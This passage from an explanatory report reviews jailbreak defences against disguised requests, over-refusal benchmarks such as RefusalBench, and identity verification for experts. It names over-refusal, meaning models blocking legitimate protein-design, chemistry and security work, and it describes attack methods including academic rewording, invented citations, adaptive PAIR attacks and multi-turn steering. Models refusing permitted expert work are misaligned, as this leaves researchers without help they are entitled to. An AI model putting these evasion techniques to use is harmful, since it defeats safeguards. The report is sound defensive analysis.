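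The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. The figure comes from only two models, and the institute credits better safety training and faster repairs as well as filters. The figure also measures how long an expert needs to find an attack. Once someone shares an attack, other people may be able to use it in minutes until the company fixes the flaw.

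A filter that withstands hundreds of hours of human attempts may fail sooner against a program that can make attempts continuously. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced "Boundary Point Jailbreaking", an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Protection also varies widely between companies and subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says his team broke some companies' latest models in about 30 minutes and others in about five hours. For requests that companies guard against less heavily, it took about 10 minutes. The AI Security Institute found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biological misuse, partly because some filters cover only one kind of harm. Many requests in JailbreakBench and AdvBench are about subjects such as hacking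 and fraud, and Anthropic's weapons filters were not built to catch them, even when they are plainly worded.

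## Can the request be simplified, or the model trained to see its purpose?

Safety filters don't change how the chat model itself interprets a request. Other defences simplify the request before the model answers it, ask the model to state the user's aim first, or train it to look past the wording. Most tests of these defences used role-play, persuasion or automatically revised requests. The InfoFlood paper tests only one of them, SmoothLLM, which adds random typing errors to the request.

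A harmless example can show how each defence works. Suppose again that a developer has trained a cooking assistant to refuse all questions about bread. It refuses "How do I bake a loaf?" but answers this:

> Which thermal and fermentative conditions would permit a hydrated wheat matrix to attain a stable, aerated crumb structure?

### Rewriting the request

In a paraphrase defence, a language model rewrites the request in its own words, and the chat model sees only the new version. If the rewrite turns the question above back into "How do I bake a loaf?", the assistant refuses. A summary works the same way but also drops whatever isn't part of the main aim. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) separates a request's goal from its framing. In one of its harmless examples, the goal is advice on protecting one's work from piracy, and the framing, which a summary would have to remove, is a long description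 of a film script about a character who wants to do this.

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), Zeng and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence against their persuasive requests on three models that are now outdated. It lowered the attack success rate from 92% to 34% on Llama 2, from 94% to 58% on GPT-3.5 and from 92% to 60% on GPT-4. They suggest it helped least on GPT-4 because a more capable model understands the altered text better.

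A paraphrase can also preserve the disguise. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 faithfully paraphrased a role-play request. The paraphrase still cast the target model as a criminal and told it to begin with an agreeable phrase, and the model complied. A rewriter told to preserve the meaning may well keep a persona or a research purpose, since both look like part of the meaning. With academic prose, it might only swap one set of technical terms for another.

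The closest test on academic material had mixed results. Ge and colleagues applied two defences, paraphrasing and retokenising, to their summaries of research on the benefits of stereotypes. Retokenising splits the text into different pieces before the model reads it. The table gives the average bias of the replies, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme).

| Model | No defence | Paraphrased | Retokenised |
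|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.71 | 1.01 | 1.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.30 | 2.63 | 2.68 |

Paraphrasing clearly reduced bias in GPT-4o's replies, but both defences slightly increased bias in the other two models. These increases are small enough to be chance, but they fit the earlier finding that a plainer summary made GPT-4o's replies a little more biased. If the harmful part of a prompt is a clear argument or a direct instruction, making the prompt easier to read may make it more effective. The result concerns biased replies, so it doesn't show that paraphrasing would make a model more likely to give dangerous instructions.

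Rewriting can also remove details that honest users need. If a baker asks about a spelt loaf with 78% water at high altitude, shortening the question to "bread recipe" would lead to a useless answer. *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves* (2025) notes that tools for removing private information from prompts can similarly strip out essential context. In Wang and colleagues' test on 80 ordinary questions, paraphrasing lowered GPT-3.5's average quality score only slightly, from 8.71 to 8.43 out of 10. The loss might be larger for long specialist questions.

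A system can keep the details of a request by using the simplified version only for a safety check. If the chat model doesn't refuse the simplified version, it answers the original. This adds a step, and an attacker can still get through by writing a request whose summary also sounds harmless.

### Random typing errors

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a request and changes some characters in each at random. With 10% of its characters changed, a question about a kettle might become:

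> Hxw do I g7t limescqle out of my kettl%?

The chat model responds to every copy. If it refuses most of them, the service refuses the request. Otherwise, the service returns one of the answers.

This makes sense against the nonsense strings that researchers find by computer search, because such a string may stop working after a few changes. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a 20-character string survives intact with probability

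0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

Dense prose should be much harder to break. A reader can usually recognise "limescqle", and a long request repeats its subject in several ways.

Yet SmoothLLM did lower InfoFlood's success rate. *InfoFlood* used five copies of each request and changed 10% of the characters:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96% | 66% |
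| Gemini 2.0 | 75% | 47% |

These rates imply falls of 28 to 35 percentage points. The published table gives GPT-4o's fall as 40 points, but 86 minus 56 is 30, so one of the table's figures must be a misprint. The abstract says that SmoothLLM and the two filters "fail to mitigate these attacks". About half or more of the requests did still succeed, but SmoothLLM prevented roughly a third of the successes on each model, while the filters prevented almost none.

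The typing errors may account for only part of the effect. InfoFlood stops revising a request once it gets one top-scoring answer, which may be luck. The developers then put the finished requests through the defence without revising them again. Some would probably have failed on a second try even without the typing errors.

The vote among the copies also makes it harder to succeed by luck. Suppose the model complies with each copy independently with probability p. The chance that it complies with at least three of the five is

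10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This comes to about 32% if p is 0.4 and about 68% if p is 0.6, so the vote makes unreliable attacks less successful and reliable ones more successful.

InfoFlood may also have lost some successes because the answers got worse, not because the model refused. It counts only answers that score 10, and a model answering a damaged question may miss details. Wang and colleagues found that SmoothLLM lowered GPT-3.5's quality score on harmless questions from 8.71 to 7.35, a much larger loss than paraphrasing caused.

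Results on persuasive requests are consistent with this. Zeng and colleagues used three versions of SmoothLLM's random changes to detect attacks, and attack success fell by 0 to 18 points. The smaller falls would make sense if requests that passed the check got their original, undamaged answers. The two teams also used different attacks and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

To separate these explanations, researchers could send InfoFlood's finished requests five times unchanged and five times with typing errors. If both versions succeeded equally often, the errors would add nothing to the effect of the repetition and the vote.

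A related defence, RA-LLM, randomly deletes parts of a request instead of changing characters. Yang and colleagues tried it on DarkCite, their attack with invented references. RA-LLM lowered the attack's success rate from 76% to 29% on Llama 2 and from 83% to 43% on GPT-4, but only from 97% to 83% on GPT-3.5. They used three copies of each request and kept the least harmful answer, so repetition probably explains some of this fall too.

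### Stating the aim first

Another defence has the model identify what the user wants before it answers. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the model first states the essential aim of the request, with attention to safety, ethics and the law. It is then told to answer with that aim in mind and to follow its safety policy. For the question about a hydrated wheat matrix, the first step should produce something like "The user wants to know how to bake bread", and the model should then refuse.

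Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight models from 2023 and 2024, mostly with role-play attacks and strings found by computer. The average success rate across five attacks fell from 82.1% to 1.1% on Vicuna 13B, and from 4.0% to 0.2% on GPT-3.5, which had already resisted most of the attacks. They did not revise the attacks in response to the defence.

Some of the results also bear on the overload explanation, because the models could evidently work out what many disguised requests were for, at least when asked. On one set of these requests, most of the models correctly stated more than 90% of the hidden aims, though without the defence the models had answered only about 30% of the same requests safely. The open model MPT-30B identified nearly all the aims but still gave harmful answers to 19.3% of the requests, even with the defence.

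However, correct recognition may not be the main reason the method works. When Zhang and colleagues replaced every stated aim with a meaningless placeholder or random text, attack success on one test set stayed below 10%, far lower than without the defence. They attribute this to the format of the exchange. The instruction to follow safety policy also remained, but it can't explain the whole effect, because attacks on Vicuna 13B still succeeded 49.8% of the time on average when the only defence was a safety reminder. The model also paid less attention to the jailbreak text in both steps, so some of the benefit may come from putting other text between the jailbreak and the final answer.

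The extra step raised the average response time from 6.1 to 8.3 seconds on GPT-3.5 and from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds on Vicuna 7B. Combining the steps into one avoided this delay and worked about as well on Vicuna 13B, but on the weaker ChatGLM-6B, 39.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6.1% for the two-step version.

It can also make harmless answers worse. In a standard comparison of answers to everyday requests, Llama 3 8B's win rate fell from 78.8% to 69.6%, and DeepSeek 67B's fell from 86.4% to 78.6%. Other models lost less, and Vicuna 13B improved slightly. Falls of eight or nine points would matter in a commercial product, although the team describes the general loss of helpfulness as insignificant.

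Later tests with stronger attacks were less favourable. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, used PAIR, which revises a request according to the model's replies. Against the two-step defence, PAIR still succeeded on 32% of JailbreakBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 60% to GPT-4.1 mini and 89% to Qwen2.5 7B. They found that the stated aims often missed the hidden harm. *DoubtProbe* (2026) uses the term "interpretive fragility" for this weakness, in which a defence that depends on a prompt's meaning fails when the model misreads it.

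### Guessing the request from the answer

Back-translation starts from a draft answer. It was designed by Wang and colleagues and works as follows:

1. The chat model drafts an answer to the original request.
2. Another model reads only the draft and guesses what the user asked. If several requests are possible, it picks the most harmful.
3. The chat model responds to the guessed request.
4. If it refuses, the service refuses the original request. Otherwise, the user gets the draft.

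In the bread example, the draft might mention flour, yeast, an hour of rising and a hot oven. From this, the second model generates the likely request, "Give me a bread recipe", which the assistant refuses. The academic wording reaches the final check only if the draft repeats it, so this method seems particularly well suited to dense prose.

Wang and colleagues did not test academic prose. The best available evidence is their results for persuasive requests, which are also fluent and often give a reason for asking. On GPT-3.5, these requests succeeded 92% of the time without a defence, 80% with SmoothLLM, 62% with paraphrasing and 30% with back-translation. Asking the model to rate its own answer for harm also avoids relying on the original wording, but 70% of the requests still succeeded. The model was apparently better at refusing a plain request than at judging an answer.

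They also ran PAIR in two ways. In one, PAIR revised its requests against the unprotected model, and the team added the defence only afterwards. In the other, it revised them against the defended model, which makes it a simple adaptive attack. The table shows the share of 50 AdvBench requests on which PAIR succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-3.5, defence added later | GPT-3.5, adaptive | Vicuna 13B, defence added later | Vicuna 13B, adaptive |
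|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% | 92% | 92% |
| SmoothLLM | 30% | 72% | 24% | 98% |
| Paraphrasing | 22% | 36% | 20% | 96% |
| Back-translation | 12% | 24% | 6% | 44% |

On Vicuna, SmoothLLM and paraphrasing were useless against an attack that could adapt to them, though they seemed effective against one that couldn't. Back-translation held up better but still failed on 44% of the requests. To adapt, PAIR needed only to be told whether its last attempt had succeeded, not how the defences worked. SmoothLLM's result on InfoFlood also looks optimistic, since that attack wasn't allowed to adapt.

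A wrong guess can make the service refuse a harmless request. To reduce this risk, Wang and colleagues check how well the guess predicts the draft. They average the log probability of the draft's first N tokens:

fit = (1/N) × Σ log P(token | guessed request, earlier tokens)

If the fit is below −2 (a typical probability of about 14% per token), they ignore the guess and return the draft. For example, "Give me a cake recipe" would fit a draft about sourdough poorly. On Vicuna, back-translation lowered the quality score for harmless questions from 6.80 to 6.34 with this check and to 6.11 without it.

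The check can't catch a guess that fits the draft but gets the purpose wrong. An answer explaining how a virus spreads through a network could suit a student, a security engineer or a criminal, and the instruction to pick the most harmful possibility makes the criminal the likelier guess. The quality test used 80 general questions, so it provides little evidence of how often specialists' purposes would be misjudged.

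Back-translation need not add much delay. On Vicuna, it raised the average time for a harmless question from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the last reply after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to show whether it's a refusal, reduced this to 50 seconds, compared with 128 for SmoothLLM. But a service that waits for the check can't show an answer while the model is writing it.

Back-translation also depends on the chat model refusing the plain request, so it can't help with a subject the model was never trained to refuse. Wang and colleagues note that it may fail on answers written in cipher.

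### Checking the sources

Some academic-style attacks rely on references, so another idea is to check whether the sources are real. Yang and colleagues tried two instructions against DarkCite. One told the model to verify any references and say when it couldn't confirm them, and the other told it to look for potentially harmful or misleading content in the references. The table gives the share of requests on which the attack failed.

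| Instruction | Llama 2 | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 24% | 0% | 3% | 17% | 11% |
| Check that sources are authentic | 64% | 11% | 80% | 53% | 52% |
| Check for harm | 86% | 13% | 98% | 99% | 74% |

Neither instruction gave the model a database or a search tool. In the published example, the model replies that it can't access an outside source. A model following this instruction might respond the same way to a genuine paper, especially one published after its training. Yang and colleagues give no results for harmless requests with references, so it is unknown how much the instruction would hinder honest researchers.

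The instruction to look for harm worked better on every model. It might have worked just as well without mentioning sources, because it reminds the model to consider whether the request is dangerous. A general safety reminder of the same length would have been a useful comparison.

A real search could catch invented papers, which would be particularly useful against DarkCite because it asks the model to summarise them. If a paper doesn't exist, the model has an honest reason not to summarise it, whatever the subject. The search would also help users who had copied a false reference by mistake. Ge and colleagues recommend outside fact-checking too, and suggest that models should admit when they lack evidence for a claim.

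But an attacker can cite a real paper, as the Paper Summary Attack and Ge's most direct test of scientific papers both did. Both would have passed a check that the cited work existed. Comparing the user's claim with the paper's text would expose some one-sided summaries, but even an accurate summary wouldn't settle whether the model should help. For example, the model can't learn from a real article about weaknesses in lock design whose door the user wants to open.

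### Training on disguised requests

Developers can also teach the model to handle disguised requests without an extra rewriting step, most obviously by adding rewritten harmful requests, paired with refusals, to its safety training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's strongest version of this training stopped harmful requests rewritten in the past tense from getting past GPT-3.5's refusals, but it also made the model refuse many more borderline harmless requests.

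Matched harmless examples could reduce this side effect. The cooking assistant's training might include a dense question about bread, with a refusal, and an equally dense question about cake, with a recipe. The assistant would then have to tell the questions apart by subject, whereas from the bread question alone it could learn to refuse technical language. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are separate filters, similarly learn from both forbidden and permitted examples.

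Yeo and colleagues trained models to state the user's aim before answering. They took 100 harmful requests, each in a plain and a disguised version. They gave both versions to a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which explained how the disguised version revealed the plain one and then wrote a safe answer. They trained the smaller models to produce this explanation and answer from the disguised version alone. For each harmful example, they added five harmless ones, also with a statement of the user's aim.

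The explanations described the aim of a request without labeling the request as safe or harmful. Yeo and colleagues reasoned that a wrong label could make the model refuse unnecessarily, while a neutral description would still allow a sensible answer. The table gives PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 99% | 98% |
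| Prompt to state the aim | 32% | 89% | 60% |
| Extra training on plain harmful requests | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Training to state the aim | 19% | 22% | 40% |

Training on more plain harmful requests didn't help, which suggests that refusals learned from plain requests carry over poorly to disguised ones, as mismatched generalisation predicts. Training the models to state a request's aim helped all three, but PAIR still succeeded on two-fifths of the requests to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Another attack, which could try up to 200 versions, succeeded on 49% of the requests to the trained Qwen model, 7% of those to Llama and none of those to GPT-4.1 mini.

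The experiment doesn't show whether stating the aim caused the improvement. The models given plain requests were trained with neither disguised examples nor statements of the aim, so either addition could explain the difference. Training a third version on the disguised requests with ordinary refusals would separate their effects.

Yeo and colleagues report that their models refused fewer harmless requests containing alarming words than models with rival defences did. But the harmless training examples weren't matched to the harmful requests in subject or style, and most came from a collection of general reasoning problems. The results therefore don't show whether a model trained this way could tell a harmful technical paragraph from a harmless one.

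Training on more attacks also has a limit. *DoubtProbe* argues that filters trained on known attacks can't cover every jailbreak, because new ones appear quickly and nobody can list them all in advance. Similarly, a chat model trained on examples of academic prose might still fail on verse.

### Reasoning about a written policy

Deliberative alignment is meant to avoid this dependence on particular attacks. In this method, OpenAI trains a model to reason from a safety policy that it is no longer shown. For the cooking assistant, the policy might be "Help with cakes and pastry, but do not explain how to make bread." The model could reason that a hydrated wheat matrix is dough and an aerated crumb structure means a risen loaf, so the policy forbids an answer. Because the rule is about the subject, the same reasoning should work for a poem about bread or a question about how people baked it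 in the past.

In principle, this training looks like a good defense against academic rewriting, but the evidence is indirect. Policy reasoning may be one reason jailbreaks in verse had a low success rate on OpenAI's models. However, Anthropic's models resisted them even better, and OpenAI's models differ from the others in many ways besides this training.

A model can also reason its way to the wrong answer, as o1-preview did with some past-tense requests. Dense academic prose with a research purpose could cause the same mistake, since the model might correctly identify the subject of the request and still conclude that the purpose makes it acceptable. Very long reasoning may weaken the refusal signal too, as it did in some open models.

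OpenAI's 2025 follow-up, which it used to train GPT-5, also rewards safe partial answers, so the model's response depends less on guessing the user's purpose. This may be better than choosing between a full answer and a refusal when a technical request has an unclear purpose. However, an attacker may be able to collect useful details from several partial answers.

In the 2026 Wharton experiment, persuasion still worked on models that reasoned before answering, which suggests that reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem, but the prompts were mostly short and simple. A closer test would train two copies of the same model on the same refusals, include reasoning about the policy in the training of only one, and compare how often each answered harmful requests written in plain and dense prose. It would also need harmless technical requests, to check that the copy trained to reason hadn't simply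 become more likely to refuse experts.

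## How can genuine experts be served without trusting how a request sounds?

Chemists, doctors and security researchers write long technical requests with citations because their work calls for it. A model that distrusted this style would refuse many of the people it could help most, while an attacker could switch to verse or the past tense. Trusting the style is no better, since anyone can use a language model to imitate it. The harm a suspicious filter does to honest users depends largely on how rare malicious requests are.

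### When almost every request is harmless

Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of malicious requests but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it flags on average

malicious: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

harmless: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

which is about 105 harmless requests for each malicious one. Catching every malicious request would only bring this down to 100. Reducing false alarms helps far more. At 0.05%, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's latest filter system refused, the ratio would be about five to one.

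The 1% is an average over all harmless requests, so it can hide a much higher rate for some users. If 5% of harmless requests are technical and the filter reacts only to technical language, all the false alarms fall on that 5%, and the filter refuses one in five harmless technical requests. A chemist might run into this every day, though most users would never notice it.

Blocking everything a filter flags is worthwhile if stopping one malicious request prevents more harm than 105 wrong refusals cause, so a high ratio doesn't prove that the filter is too strict. Anthropic argues that a successful biological attack could have unusually severe consequences, which is a reason to accept more false alarms about biology than about, say, insults. But the wrong refusals also do serious harm if some of them delay work on vaccines.

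### How often models refuse legitimate science

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving models requests they ought to answer, and *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier tests. XSTest has 250 safe requests, some of which models refused because the wording resembled something unsafe. OR-Bench extended this to 80,000 requests and showed that models with stronger safety training tended to over-refuse more. A smaller test, Forbidden Science, used questions about controlled substances to test four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions and a Mistral model refused none, though both models are now outdated.

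RefusalBench has 47 protein-design tasks, each in a benign, a borderline and a "dual-use" version. Dual-use work could help or harm people. One task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. The versions of each task are about equally long and otherwise involve much the same work.

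In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1%, or about one answer in 705, to 94.6%. Since a third of the prompts were benign, the model with the highest rate must have refused at least 84% of the benign ones.

A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model refuses the right requests. For that, the researchers used Youden's J, which in its general form is

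J = (share of risky requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused)

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests, so it probably refused more of the safer ones.

The score depends on the benchmark's definition of risk, which is based on the target's official classification. A protein that binds to a toxin might be the start of a treatment for it, so some refusals that raise a model's J could be over-refusals.

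The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through the other providers' services, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 78 after allowing for the small number of models. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from the service around the models rather than the models themselves. If they are right, training the chat model to understand scientists better would do little to reduce these refusals.

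Some laboratories now have a language model run a chain of design programs, so a refusal at one step stops the whole chain. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of this kind in which three of six leading models refused every task.

Models that refuse too many requests in one area can refuse too few in another. BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 398 high-risk biology requests that models should refuse and 144 harmless ones they should answer. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, the second-best result among 13 models, so at least 11 of them failed to refuse more than a third. The report also found that Beam answered only slightly fewer of the harmless requests than the other models did.

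None of this directly measures the penalty for sounding like an expert. RefusalBench keeps the wording similar by design, so its results show how models respond to a subject.

Blocking by subject can be stricter still. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with guardrails that flagged messages on most topics in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. Within two days, a researcher still got the model to comply with requests about explosives and dangerous chemistry.

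### What Cisco tested

News coverage in July 2026 appeared to show chatbots both giving out dangerous information and blocking legitimate experts. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, The Next Web's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five exchanges by gradually steering the conversation. The headline gives a success rate of 88%. The article also says that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers from the CDC, the US public health agency, who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak.

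That figure almost certainly comes from a different test. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco's own report from May, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from the same five companies that The Next Web lists and found success rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. Their test covered harmful requests in general, including murder, bomb threats and hate speech. The report gives no separate result for biological weapons and doesn't mention the CDC.

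Conley and Chang compared single prompts with attacks that adapted over several turns:

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |

Cisco tested the models directly, without the filters and instructions that companies add to their chatbots, so the success rates don't describe ChatGPT or Claude as the public uses them. Cisco also picked some prompts because they were known to work well. But the rates count individual attempts, and there were nearly five per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher. Cisco sells software that protects AI systems and says its findings inform that product.

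The claim about five turns therefore depends on the newspaper's account, without a published success rate. There is less evidence about the CDC incident, which The Next Web covers in one sentence, with no details of what the researchers asked or whether Claude itself or a filter stopped them. That incident was separate from Cisco's test, and Cisco didn't block the researchers.

An attacker who starts with broad questions and slowly gets more specific is hard to tell from a scientist, because most technical conversations go that way. A model that refused requests because the user was persistent would turn away some genuine experts, as would one that refused them because of jargon.

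### Judging the answer instead of the asker

A model can avoid guessing who is asking by considering what its answer would let anyone do. This is the idea behind safe completions, OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5, which multiplies scores for safety and helpfulness. Suppose someone asks in elaborate technical prose how to open a locked filing cabinet, and the developer's policy forbids instructions for picking locks. With invented scores, three possible answers might compare like this:

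| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for picking the lock | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| How to order a new key using the number on the lock | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The advice about a new key scores highest whether the user is a locksmith, a burglar or an office worker who has lost the key. A false credential or an invented citation should make no difference, because it doesn't change what the answer contains. But the model still has to recognise a dangerous detail when it is about to write one, and persuasive wording might affect that judgement too.

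This approach helps most when the user can do without the dangerous part. A locksmith who needs to pick the lock gets a friendlier reply but is no closer to opening the cabinet. Over-refusal benchmarks can easily miss this loss. On the dual-use prompts in RefusalBench, nine of 18 leading models tended to hedge but still give some help, and a simple count of refusals doesn't distinguish such answers from complete ones.

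For cybersecurity, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating each request on five properties:

- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much technical skill the task takes
- how much the answer would help defenders
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

The last of these takes the base rate into account without requiring a guess about the particular user. Technical complexity here means the level of skill involved, from apprentice to expert, so adding jargon to a request shouldn't change its rating.

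Content can also mislead. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) found that refusal rates were about 7 percentage points lower for requests presented as improvements to a document. The drop was the same size for requests whose results would be accurate but misleading because of what they left out. For example, a user might ask for a shorter description of a study's methods that omits its use of artificial training images. Every sentence in the answer could be true and harmless, so checking the answer alone would reveal nothing wrong.

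### Checking who is asking

The Next Web argues that making models helpful to scientists makes them helpful to everyone else. That holds only if a model treats all its users alike. A company could instead give some people more access after checking who they are. The check has to happen outside the conversation, because anyone can type "I'm a toxicologist" and a model's reaction to claims of authority may have little to do with expertise.

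OpenAI runs a programme of this kind called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the programme's principle as broad access for defenders that grows "with trust, validation, and safeguards". The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited group of partners. In April, OpenAI began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend important software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

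An individual qualifies for OpenAI's cybersecurity program by verifying their identity, and a company can apply for its whole team. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that members can move to higher tiers by giving further proof that they work in cyber defence. Members in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to refuse legitimate security research less often. It can also help analyse a program for weaknesses or malicious behaviour without its source code, which security teams often have to do with suspected malware.

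The same request can deserve different treatment depending on how likely its sender is to be malicious. Suppose requests from verified users are a tenth as likely to be malicious, at one in 100,000. The filter from the earlier example would then wrongly flag about 1,050 of their requests for each malicious one it caught. A company could reasonably loosen the filter for them and leave it unchanged for everyone else. This works only if verification screens out malicious users, and OpenAI's programme is too new for there to be much evidence on that.

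### Monitoring, resold accounts and downloadable models

An identity check shows who opened an account, but not what that person intends or who uses the account later, so companies also have to watch for misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of people asking Claude for work that might contribute to biological weapons, three involving viruses and two involving toxins. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes several in detail. The users' accounts were not part of a trusted-access programme, but the cases show how much a company can learn from information outside the conversation.

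Two of the cases involved what looked like grant applications, a normal kind of scientific writing. In one, the application appeared to be for civilian researchers, but Anthropic found that the work would take place at a military facility. The request had come through another company's platform, which used resellers and sent its traffic through the United States to get around Anthropic's regional blocks. Anthropic noticed the other case because someone had created the account through a reselling service, with a randomly generated name. The research hadn't raised an alarm at first.

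Innocent people can show the same signals. In a third case, Anthropic grew suspicious of a researcher outside the US who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals and used a random username, a private email service and a rented server. Someone who only wants privacy might use all three. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* stresses that Anthropic doesn't know whether the people it blocked were trying to make a weapon.

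Verification would let such researchers show that they are genuine, provided they can obtain it. OpenAI's programme admits individuals, but its most permissive tier was at first open only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, according to TestingCatalog, a site that follows new AI products. Someone who finds software flaws in their spare time, with no employer or publications to cite, may struggle to give the further proof that the higher tiers require. The problem could be worse in biology, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic blocks can't get even ordinary access.

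Verification also links a person's real name to questions they might prefer to keep private, such as a doctor's questions about a patient's overdose or a company's questions about an unfixed flaw in its own software. Some services promise not to store conversations, which protects these users but leaves less to review after an incident. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the military project, the same people repeatedly tried to reach Claude through such services.

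A stolen or resold account is more dangerous when it belongs to a trusted user, because whoever takes it over also gets the looser filter. Repeated identity checks and alerts for sudden changes in use would reduce the risk, but they would also mean more work for honest members and more monitoring. A company can also limit what each tier unlocks, so that an account approved for analysing malware doesn't also give access to sensitive biology.

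Neither approach restrains a model that anyone can download. Its user needs no account, can run it without a filter and can train away its refusals. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports that Cisco's multi-turn attacks on eight such models had success rates from 25.86% on a small Google model to 92.78% on Mistral Large-2. Checking identities therefore protects the public mainly where a company's own models can do something dangerous that downloadable ones can't. As downloadable models improve, companies would need to review which restrictions still justify the burden on experts.
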